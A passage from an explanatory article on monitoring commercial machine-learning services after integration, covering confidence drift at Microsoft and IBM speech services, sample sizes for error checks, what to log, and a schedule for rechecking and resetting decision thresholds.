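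Chen and colleagues found that the average confidence of Microsoft's speech service on spoken digits rose by 31.7% from 2020 to 2021, counting only the recordings that got the same answer in both years. Its accuracy on the whole collection fell by 1.5%. An integrator who estimated accuracy from the confidence scores would have inferred a large improvement. IBM's average confidence fell slightly while its accuracy rose, so integrators can't assume that confidence and accuracy even move in the same direction.

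Statistics of this kind also cannot detect a change in which answers are correct. If a harmless word becomes an insult, the moderation service can return the same labels and scores as before. Someone has to label recent inputs by the current standard, because old benchmark labels record what moderators used to think.

Monitoring a threshold takes a modest number of labels, but more than a quick spot check provides. Suppose the limit on risk is 5%, and staff check a random sample of accepted answers each month. With 100 answers and an alarm at 10 or more errors, they would detect a rise in the true risk to 10% only 55% of the time. With 200 answers and an alarm at 17 or more, they would detect it about 79% of the time, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of months when the risk is exactly 5%.

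### A monitoring routine

The integrator should start by recording enough to reconstruct any decision. For each request, the log should contain:

- the date and time, and the input itself or, if privacy rules forbid keeping it, a few measurements such as brightness or length
- the model version requested and the version returned
- the settings, including any prompt and list of options
- the complete reply with every score, not just the top label
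- the threshold in force, the program's decision and the result of any review

Complete replies are worth saving because a retired model can't be run again. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, the researchers could repeat much of their analysis only because they had saved 293 raw outputs. The threshold belongs in a separate file, like the one Threshy exports, along with the model version, the date and the benchmark dataset used to set it.

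The following schedule would suit an application that receives about 1,000 requests a day and whose errors are moderately serious. The intervals and limits are starting points, and an application with dangerous errors would need tighter ones.

| When | What to check | What to do if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Send 5 to 20 fixed inputs and compare the replies with the stored ones | Run the full benchmark dataset the same day |
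| Every week | Compare the acceptance rate and score distribution with those of normal weeks | Label a random sample of 200 recent accepted answers |
| Every month | Label 200 random accepted answers by the current standard, and run the full benchmark dataset | Choose a new threshold if errors exceed the limit |
| Before a new version or a retirement date | Run the old and new models on the same recent examples | Choose a threshold for the new model before switching |

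A failed daily or weekly check is a reason to collect labels, not to move the threshold. If the integrator lowers the threshold whenever the acceptance rate drops, the program may accept the poor photographs that caused the drop.

The integrator should set a new threshold after changing the model, prompt or options, when errors on either the labelled sample or the benchmark dataset exceed the limit, or when the costs of errors or reviews change. A change in costs is easy to forget, for example when an application loses its reviewers.

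Until the new threshold is ready, the integrator can return to the previous pinned version if the provider still offers it, or send more cases to people. The integrator should choose the new threshold using recent labelled inputs from across the whole range of scores, because a sample of accepted answers leaves out those that a lower threshold would let in. The integrator should add some of these inputs to the benchmark dataset and correct any old labels that no longer apply. If no threshold meets the limit on the recent examples, the program should stop acting on those answers automatically until the integrator finds a better service.
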